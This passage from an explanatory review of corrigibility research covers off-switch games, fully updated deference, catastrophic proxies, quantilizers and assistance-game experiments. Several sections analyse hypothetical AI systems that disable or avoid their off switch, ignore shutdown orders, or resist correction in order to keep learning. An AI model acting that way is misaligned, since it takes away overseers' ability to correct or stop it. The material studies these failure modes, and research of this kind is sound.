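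A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests a compromise between averaging and taking the minimum: forbid any plan with at least a 5% chance of scoring below some threshold. This would block the plan that scores badly under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.3, but would allow a plan that scores badly only under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01. The commenter considers the rule inelegant because the 5% and the threshold are both arbitrary.

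### Choosing at random among good actions

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits optimisation directly. The designers supply a distribution of actions they consider fairly safe, such as those a human gardener might take. The AI ranks these actions by its estimate of their value and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm from any set of bad actions also rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *q* is 1%, that factor is 100. Suppose one human action in 10,000 is a disaster that the AI badly overrates. An AI that always takes the top-scoring action may choose a disaster every time. A quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time with *q* = 1%, and at most 0.1% of the time with *q* = 10%.

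This guarantee holds even if the AI doesn't know which actions it overrates and the true hypothesis isn't in its pool, but it requires disasters to be rare in the original distribution. A commenter objects that even the top 1% of all possible arrangements of Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski replies that the distribution is over actions, and that a robot sending random commands to its motors is unlikely to rearrange the planet.

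The risk also accumulates. An AI that runs a 1% risk in each of 100 independent decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A smaller *q* makes the AI more useful but also riskier.

Demski is drawn to the idea that better knowledge of people's values justifies more optimisation, but never an unlimited amount. He does not claim that quantilization is the final answer. The AI Safety Camp team points out that ordinary machine learning already has a mild version of this limit. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, hovers around the best settings without quite reaching them if its step size is fixed. The team conjectures that roughly the same is true of the variants developers use in practice.

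### A proxy that is wrong in very few places

Two papers from 2026 prove that a powerful optimiser can cause disaster even when its proxy is only slightly wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it hard enough always drives human value to its lowest possible level. They then ask which safety checks would exclude every catastrophic proxy.

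Suppose first that the world has a finite number of states, and that people value each state between 0 and 1, with none at exactly 1. If a check allows the proxy to be wrong about even one state, a catastrophic proxy can pass. For example, suppose an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If the proxy matches the first three values but gives the last setting a 1, an AI optimising it will cause the crash. With 30 switches there are over a billion settings, and one such error among them would be enough to cause a crash.

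If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue all of those states. This means it has to be wrong about more states, so the check can be slightly looser.

The result is worse when the world varies continuously. The check then requires the proxy to be within some tolerance of human values in all but a small fraction of cases. Some catastrophic proxy passes no matter how small the tolerance and the fraction are. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike of high value at the worst possible state.

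A proxy that is close to the true value everywhere would be safe to optimise. If it is never wrong by more than 0.01, the plan that maximises it is at most 0.02 worse than the best plan. The danger comes from large errors in cases that the check rarely samples.

Averaging can help with such errors. Suppose a value learner has 1,000 hypotheses, each with a spike at a different bad state. The average gives each of those states a value of only about 0.001, so a truly good state easily scores higher. But if all 1,000 hypotheses spike at the same bad state, the average does too. Hypotheses based on similar data collected by similar people are likely to share at least some errors.

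In a third version, the proxy responds to every attribute that people care about but may trade them off differently than people do. A restaurant AI's proxy might rise with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that for any trade-off at the limit of what is possible, there is a proxy that selects it. An average of functions that rise with both attributes also rises with both, so a value learner's mixture is a proxy of this kind too.

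These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say their spiked function is not particularly natural. Estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy would require a distribution over the proxies that training produces, which nobody has. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers.

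### How much would the designers have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who analysed the robot that never stops digging, have also tried to estimate how much information a safe objective needs. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), they consider an AI that receives a fixed proxy, learns how its environment works, and then chooses the plan that maximises the proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about.

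They define a result as catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a threshold *T* set between two benchmarks. The higher benchmark is a humanoid robot that follows an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower benchmark is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

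To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this many bits of information about the true utility function:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[T\log_2\frac{T}{\varepsilon}+(1-T)\log_2\frac{1-T}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

Here ε is the average true value from optimising the best arbitrary function, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number *p* is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by *p* matters because an outcome that the designers describe may be impossible, so they need to list many alternatives.

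For example, if *T* is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers. For an AI that maintains an electricity company's software, they suggest describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. How worrying the bound is depends on ε and *p*, which nobody has measured.

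The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes that share a value and get a bound of the same form. They argue that *p* may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if some broad group, such as "the grid keeps running as it does now", were acceptable and nearly always achievable, *p* would be close to 1 and the multiplier would almost disappear.

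They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the AI is penalised for straying too far from harmless, uninformed behaviour. Under a mild condition, for any positive information budget, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better result than the uninformed behaviour. As with the quantilizer, optimising a flawed objective moderately can be useful. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right strength.

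The first theorem only partly applies to a value learner. It assumes that the proxy is complete before the AI learns about its environment, and that the outcomes the AI can bring about provide no information about the true utility function. When a value learner asks a question, the possible answers depend on what people want, so it can get information from its environment that the designers did not supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as a possible way around the theorem, but leave its guarantees to future work. Any advantage comes from further evidence, so it lasts only while people can still tell the AI something it doesn't know.

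## What remains of the uncertainty once the AI has learned all it can?

An AI has a reason to let people stop it as long as they know something about their values that it doesn't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has based much of his approach to AI safety on this idea. Almost any fixed goal gives a capable machine a motive to stay switched on because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell hopes that a machine that is unsure of its goal will treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has the goal wrong. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or turn it off.

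### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) formalises this hope as a very small assistance game. A robot has a plan worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

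A rational human lets the plan go ahead if *U* is positive and presses the switch if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The right side is the best the robot can do without the human. The left side can't be smaller, because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0. This is Good's theorem about free evidence again, with the human's decision as the evidence. The two sides are equal only if the robot is already sure that the plan isn't harmful, or sure that it isn't beneficial.

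Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The table gives the robot's expected score.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the human never errs, the robot waits in both cases. When the robot is 60% confident that its action is good, the human's veto removes a 40% chance of losing 10, so waiting is worth 4 more than acting. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth only 0.1 more.

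The robot gains by waiting because the human's choice depends on *U*. If lightning rather than the human might trip the switch, waiting would multiply the plan's expected value by the chance that lightning doesn't strike. The robot could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

### A human who makes mistakes

In the last column of the table, the robot waits when it is 60% sure of its plan but acts alone when it is 99% sure. With equal gains and losses, it waits only if its plan is more likely to be bad than the human is to make a mistake. A robot that is 99% sure would therefore wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

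The stakes also matter. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief about *U* and any rate of human error. In their model, waiting is worth

$$p_+\,r_+\,e_+\;+\;p_-\,(1-r_-)\,e_-$$

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the plan is good or bad, and *e*₊ and *e*₋ are its average values in those two cases. The human decides correctly with probability *r*₊ if the plan is good and *r*₋ if it is bad. Compared with acting, waiting loses the good plans that the human wrongly blocks and avoids the bad ones that she rightly blocks. If the 1% of bad plans were worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting would score −0.1 and waiting would score about 8.9, even if the human errs 5% of the time. In this example, the robot waits if a bad plan would lose more than about 52. A confident robot may therefore defer if it knows how bad its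 mistakes could be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth *U*, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises as plans get better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. As the robot learns more, σ² shrinks and the first term approaches zero, but a human who sometimes errs will still overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to the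 school, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Designers might try to preserve the robot's deference by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but that makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the human gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of plans the robot can choose from.

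### More than one round

The original game has one round, and interrupting the human doesn't lower the score. Freedman and Gleave relax both assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games). If an interruption lowers the score by more than 0.1, the robot in the second row of the table acts without asking, even if the human never errs. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that would be safe but that nobody would keep, because it asks whether to switch itself off before it rinses each plate or touches each cushion.

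Repeating the game causes a different problem. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the human responds to the robot's first plan by ordering it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the plan is bad. But it has a second plan, which has a 1% chance of being worth +10 in every round and is otherwise harmful. If the robot stays on and proposes the second plan, a rational human will approve it only if it is good, so staying on is worth 0.01 × 10 × 99 = 9.9. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

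Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also answer "wait", which means the robot should drop the plan but stay on. An order to switch off then implies that none of the robot's other plans is worth trying either, so a robot that trusts the human has no reason to disobey. The fix depends on that trust, which is harder to justify when the human has to judge long and complicated plans. Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that their disobedient robots mostly pause or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

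### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a more basic objection, which he calls the *problem of fully updated deference*. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. A capable AI can often find this out, and then it has no further reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this in their conclusion. In their game, the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. If it has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide. For example, in the first row of the table, waiting for the human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5. If the robot could study her old messages and then judge the plan with a 1% error rate, disabling the switch would be worth 5.9.

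The AI can stop deferring to the human while it is still uncertain whether its plan is good. Suppose it has taken in all the evidence it can get and still gives the plan a 1% chance of being bad. Nothing the human does now will change that figure, including pressing the switch, because the AI has already worked out what she would do in each case and why. Her decision therefore gives it no new information about the plan. If the AI expects her to press the switch 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9.8 = 9.31, while acting is worth 9.8. In the table, the same 1% of doubt made waiting worth 9.9, because the human's answer could resolve it.

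Once the AI has learned all it can, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and pursues the result as a single goal, its *fully updated target*. If two utility functions, *U*₁ and *U*₂, remain possible with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and no available evidence distinguishes them, it maximises 0.7*U*₁ + 0.3*U*₂ from then on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same mathematical point at the start of their paper: an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace the distribution with its average. They present the off switch as an exception because pressing it gives the agent new information. Yudkowsky argues that this exception ends once pressing the switch can no longer teach the agent anything about its reward function.

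The AI may also act on this before it has learned anything, as Scott Alexander explains in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In his example, an AI has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. That rules out the first theory and leaves the other two equally likely.

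Suppose the AI would score 100 for making whichever of the two remaining products people want, and 0 for making the other. If it guesses, or divides its effort equally, it expects to score 50. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue their own goals less efficiently and achieve, say, 60. Among these options it prefers to be off, which is CHAI's case for corrigibility. But the AI could also resist, find out which product people want, and then make it. If the delay loses only 5 points, it expects to score 95 this way, so it resists now because of what it expects to learn later.

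The AI counts the 95 as a benefit to people. But in Alexander's story, people want neither paperclips nor staples. The AI asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips. It has resolved every doubt it could have, but the result is still worthless because every theory in its pool was about paperclips or staples.

Yudkowsky considers two ways designers might prevent the AI from reaching this point. They could give it doubts that no observation can resolve, but then it would learn nothing from human behaviour and would have no reason to defer in the first place. They could instead make it believe that people's behaviour is compatible with several sets of values. The AI would then want to leave matters to people only if what they do is fairly good by all of those sets, and a more capable AI could probably find something better by all of them.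 To let people switch it off, the AI would have to conclude from their attempt that its whole method of learning is wrong, and it can't reach that conclusion using Bayes' rule.

### One wrong sign

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses a small game to show how an ordinary programming error can have this effect. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action's 1.

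Even if the faulty robot learns θ perfectly, it will still choose the risky action, whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses bring the average result down to −1.05 at best, even though the other 95% of games go well. Adding an order to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

If the designers build in a shutdown button that the robot has to obey, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that does something else. But if the robot can avoid the places where the button works, the faulty one will, and the average becomes negative again. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for the case where every other safeguard has failed. The theorems about deference don't cover that case, because they assume that the robot's beliefs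 about values are correct.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports a related result about robots that decide whether to follow orders. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, there is a positive probability that the robot will keep taking suboptimal actions indefinitely.

### Where the two camps disagree

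Ivan Vendrov argues that none of this is a strong objection to giving AI systems uncertain goals. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI gives the true utility function a probability of zero. Everyone who favours uncertain goals agrees that this would be fatal, and Vendrov treats it as a separate problem. An AI that gives the true function some probability might still refuse to shut down because it believes it can do better for people by staying on. Vendrov argues that if this belief is correct, people lose by switching the AI off, and if it is wrong, the AI's beliefs are badly calibrated and need fixing.

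In the paperclip example, if people really wanted either red paperclips or yellow staples, the AI that resists would give them 95 instead of 60. Vendrov accepts that a very capable AI could still have false beliefs. He worries less about bugs, which threaten almost any approach, than about competition between developers, who may select systems for getting things done rather than for having true beliefs.

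Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replies that Vendrov sets aside the problem corrigibility was meant to solve. Researchers want a corrigible AI because they expect to get the prior or the observation model wrong, and want to be able to correct the AI when they do. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about values doesn't give them that ability. The learning procedure still has to produce the right answer given unlimited evidence, which many researchers think is very difficult.

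The two agree that the AI will eventually stop deferring to people, whether or not its prior and observation model are correct. This does no harm if both are correct, but if either is wrong, the AI's target is a proxy. They disagree about which case a safety proposal should be judged on. Christiano's position seems stronger, at least where the proposal's selling point is that people can switch the AI off, because Carey's faulty robot disobeys when obedience matters most.

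Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely the bad case is. In an exchange included in Alexander's post, Russell says that an AI could become sure of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop asking. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and he believes that for any learning rule anyone can currently write down, the average at that point will be far from what people value. Alexander doesn't take a side, but he identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

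Russell's condition is too narrow. In the village hall example, the true hypothesis started with a positive probability, but the cleaning robot still became almost certain of the proxy because its observation model was wrong. A wide prior doesn't protect against that kind of error. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule anyone can write down is much stronger, and the exchange contains no proof of it.

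Russell also argues that if the AI's target differs from the true utility so slightly that people get 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own. This follows from his definition of a slight difference, which is based on how much people lose. Alexander, describing MIRI's view, says that an AI would resist shutdown even if its goal were only 0.1% different from ours. Both claims can be true, because the AI can resist shutdown and still do nearly everything people want, provided that the difference stays small when it optimises hard. The proxies with a thin spike of value don't meet that condition.

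They also differ over what the AI may do while it is learning. Russell says that "do nothing and keep observing" is just another plan, and people might object to it if, for instance, the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. An AI that isn't sure people will accept the plan should therefore announce it and let them decide. If the plan is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem with it. Yudkowsky answers that an AI can foresee the day when it will have all the evidence and act on it, and will protect itself until then. Russell's point holds as long as asking people is the AI's best way to find out whether they would object, but fails when the AI can predict their answer or when staying on is right under every hypothesis in its pool.

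According to Christiano, Russell replied to the worry about the limit in a conversation between them by suggesting that cognitive science might keep pace with AI. Inferring people's goals correctly may be very hard in the limit, but the best prior available at each stage would then be good enough for the AI systems in use. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to last for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. Under this approach, designers would have to replace the prior repeatedly, and the AI would have a reason to resist each replacement, just as the gardening robot had a reason to avoid a corrected observation model. The post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* raises the same problem.

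### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In all of these games, the human knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In this game, the AI sometimes does best by acting without giving the human a chance to stop it, even though it shares her goal exactly and she is perfectly rational.

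In their main example, a human asks an AI to write code that deletes some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI's code suits either the old version or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
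| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has written. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Always asking is worth 1 on average.

The AI can do better by running the old-version code immediately and asking only about the new-version code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but her refusals now only prevent crashes. The four outcomes are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. No pair of strategies has a higher average, so the best possible assistant acts without asking the human half the time.

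If the AI could tell her which code it had written, she would make the right choice in every case and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer without losing anything. If it can report only part of what it knows, it may instead defer less often.

Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In another variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

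| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking would raise the average to about 1.17, but the assistant can get 1.33 by running type A code without asking and letting her decide about type B, where she will block the one disastrous combination. Her better information helps her judge type B code, and the assistant benefits most from this when it doesn't ask her about type A.

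Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human already knows everything the AI observes, and that it never needs to defer if it already knows everything the human observes. The second result bears directly on Yudkowsky's argument, because it means that an AI that has learned everything people could tell it has no need to defer to them, even if its goal is exactly right.

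The AI bypasses the human only when that raises her expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what she wants. In the file example, she might care about being asked before anybody deletes her files, and the table doesn't include that. They also note that their game has only one round and assumes that getting feedback takes no time or effort, and that nobody knows how often situations like these examples arise in practice.

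### Deference from other sources

Some recent proposals try to make an AI accept shutdown without relying on its doubts about its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It instead offers a way to modify any given goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the partially observable game but gives the AI several separate, ranked objectives in place of a single reward. One of them penalises any opening move that permanently removes future options.

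*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that the original result depends on calibrated uncertainty in the AI and sufficiently rational interventions by the human. It contrasts that result with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. This agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it gains nothing by preventing shutdown, even if it is certain of its goal.

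These designs aim to keep the switch working after the AI has stopped learning about values. They don't improve the goal it pursues. A modification that works for any goal also works for a proxy, so people would still have to notice that the AI was pursuing the wrong goal and press the switch in time.

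## What have experiments with uncertain objectives shown?

Over the past decade, researchers have built systems that treat their own objective as uncertain, first in small simulated worlds and later in language models. Experimenters can't measure whether such a system does what people want without knowing what people want, so in most of these studies they write down a true utility function, hide it from the system and check how well the system serves it. This makes the results easy to score, but the experimenters usually also make sure that the true function is among the system's hypotheses.

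### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. But the robot is deployed somewhere that also contains lava, which she never considered. A robot that optimises her function as written gets no penalty for lava, so it drives straight through it.

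Their alternative is a robot that treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. Its observation model assumes that she is more likely to write a function if a robot following it in the world she had in mind would do well by her true utility:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta\,E[\,w^*\cdot\,\phi(\xi)\,]}$$

Here *w̃* is the list of weights Alice wrote for the different kinds of terrain, and *w\** is the list she should have written. *ξ* is the route that a robot following *w̃* would take in the training world *M̃*, and *φ(ξ)* measures how much of each terrain that route crosses. β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. No route in the training world crosses lava, so the lava weight in *w\** doesn't affect the right side, and the robot is as unsure about lava after reading Alice's function as it was before.

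The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with slightly less of the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often each robot entered lava in four set-ups:

- In the simplest, the robot's sensors could identify every terrain, including lava.
- In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one of them and like grass to the other.
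- In the third, the robot had no lava detector. It saw each square as 50 numbers, and Alice's function was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar ground.
- The fourth was the same, except that Alice's function used a classifier that could only answer "dirt", "grass" or "target".

The uncertain robot reliably avoided the lava in the first two set-ups and did nearly as well in the third. The fourth was much harder for both robots because the classifier often mistook at least one lava square for the target.

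The robot was pessimistic as well as uncertain. It scored each route by the lowest reward given by any of the reward functions sampled from its posterior. The experiment compared this robot with the literal one, but did not include a robot that had the same posterior and maximised expected reward. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from the uncertainty and how much from the pessimism.

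The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* comes close to answering the question by argument. Maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as maximising their average, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Suppose each step is worth −1, and a robot can take a five-step route that crosses one lava square or a nine-step route that avoids lava. The robot thinks crossing lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so the expected reward is −5 for the short route and −9 for the long one, and the robot crosses the lava.

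| How the robot scores routes | Short route through lava | Long route around it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Alice's function literally | −5 | −9 |
| Averages over its posterior | −5 | −9 |
| Uses the worst case in its posterior | −15 | −9 |

The robot that averages drives into the lava, just like the literal one. With this prior, only the pessimistic robot avoids it, and it relies on the posterior to identify what to avoid. A pessimistic robot whose only hypothesis was Alice's function would also take the short route. The averaging robot would have gone around too if its prior had given unfamiliar ground an average penalty of more than 4 points a square, but the designers would have had to build that in.

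The worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava, and they expect it would be more useful for the robot to ask the designer about whatever it is unsure of. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also treats inferring the posterior and planning cautiously as separate steps, and lists several ways to plan cautiously.

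The 2017 result had a third ingredient, the reference point that a worst-case planner needs. If the designers define one action's reward as zero under every hypothesis, the robot will choose another action only if that action has a positive reward under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points in a preliminary comparison that used the first two set-ups. The best was the mix of terrain that the robot would have crossed in training, which makes the robot default to something like its training behaviour. Some of the benefit therefore came from a built-in preference for familiar terrain.

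The experiment shows that a robot can recognise one kind of bad proxy, a reward function that doesn't account for some feature of the world because the feature was missing when somebody wrote the function. The method needs an accurate record of the training world and a hypothesis close to the truth. For example, if a robot sees terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those numbers would match what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, also assume that her errors are random and leave systematic ones to later work.

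### People who teach

A year earlier, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had defined assistance games. The off-switch game is a small example of one. In most earlier methods, the robot watched a person who acted as if it weren't there, but in an assistance game the person has a reason to teach the robot.

The main example is about paperclips and staples. The value of a paperclip to the human is θ and the value of a staple is 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

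Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she cares about both almost equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50 to her, 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

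Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated grid, where a simulated person steered a robot for the first half of each game and the robot then continued alone from a random position. The researchers compared two kinds of demonstration across 500 random reward functions. In the first, the person went to the most rewarding place and stayed there. In the second, the person chose a route that also showed the robot other good places. The second kind led the robot to better estimates of the reward function and better behaviour, whether the function had three features or ten. It worked best when the robot assumed that the person was fairly rational but not perfectly so. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfection, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

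In the second phase, the robot can't learn anything more, so it pursues its fully updated target. This did no harm on the grid because the experimenters drew the true function from the robot's prior.

### Building an unknown house

For nearly ten years, researchers tested assistance games only on problems with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

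In their game, a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of *Minecraft*, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose one whenever either makes a mistake.

No computer could keep a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to predict, from everything that has happened so far, how likely each type of block is at each position. These probabilities are enough to calculate an expected score, because the points add up block by block. The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant searches possible sequences of moves using an extension of the method behind AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It favours moves with a high average score across the houses it considers possible,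 which approximates Dewey's rule. Unlike the lava robot, it adds no pessimism.

The first experiment compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a simulated builder. The plain version of PPO contributed nothing, and its best variant built 7% of the house. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint loses points for most of its early guesses, so PPO mostly learned to leave the blocks alone. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated builder placed or removed from 200 to 158.

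A proxy can easily get into such a system. In one PPO variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to make the signal less noisy, and its contribution rose from about 2% to 3.5%. They warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicts what the builder will do next and does it, much as code-completion tools do. The other starts from the same network and learns from recordings to copy an expert human helper. Each assistant worked with a simulated builder on 1,000 houses not seen in training.

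| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They did not train an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots. People would have had to judge single moves, such as whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The results therefore don't show that assistance games do better than that method.

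In a study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that copies experts, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two blocks that it had placed wrongly, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

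This is good evidence that an AI can act sensibly while unsure which of an enormous number of goals is right. It is much weaker evidence that such an AI would avoid optimising a proxy. During training, the assistant's score came directly from the blueprint, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant had to work out which house the participants had been told to build, and whether they would have liked to live in it made no difference.

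Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, a second would play the assistant, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect less deception than with human ratings, because an assistant that fools the user would still have to satisfy the judge. But the judge's verdict would replace the game's blueprint, and it could be wrong in ways the blueprint can't.

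### When the assistant is wrong about people

The assistant in *Minecraft* learned by working with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the effect of an inaccurate simulation. They compared eight models of human builders. Two were based on the assumption that people choose nearly the best moves. Three copied the moves in 18 recorded sessions with five people, and three combined copying with planning.

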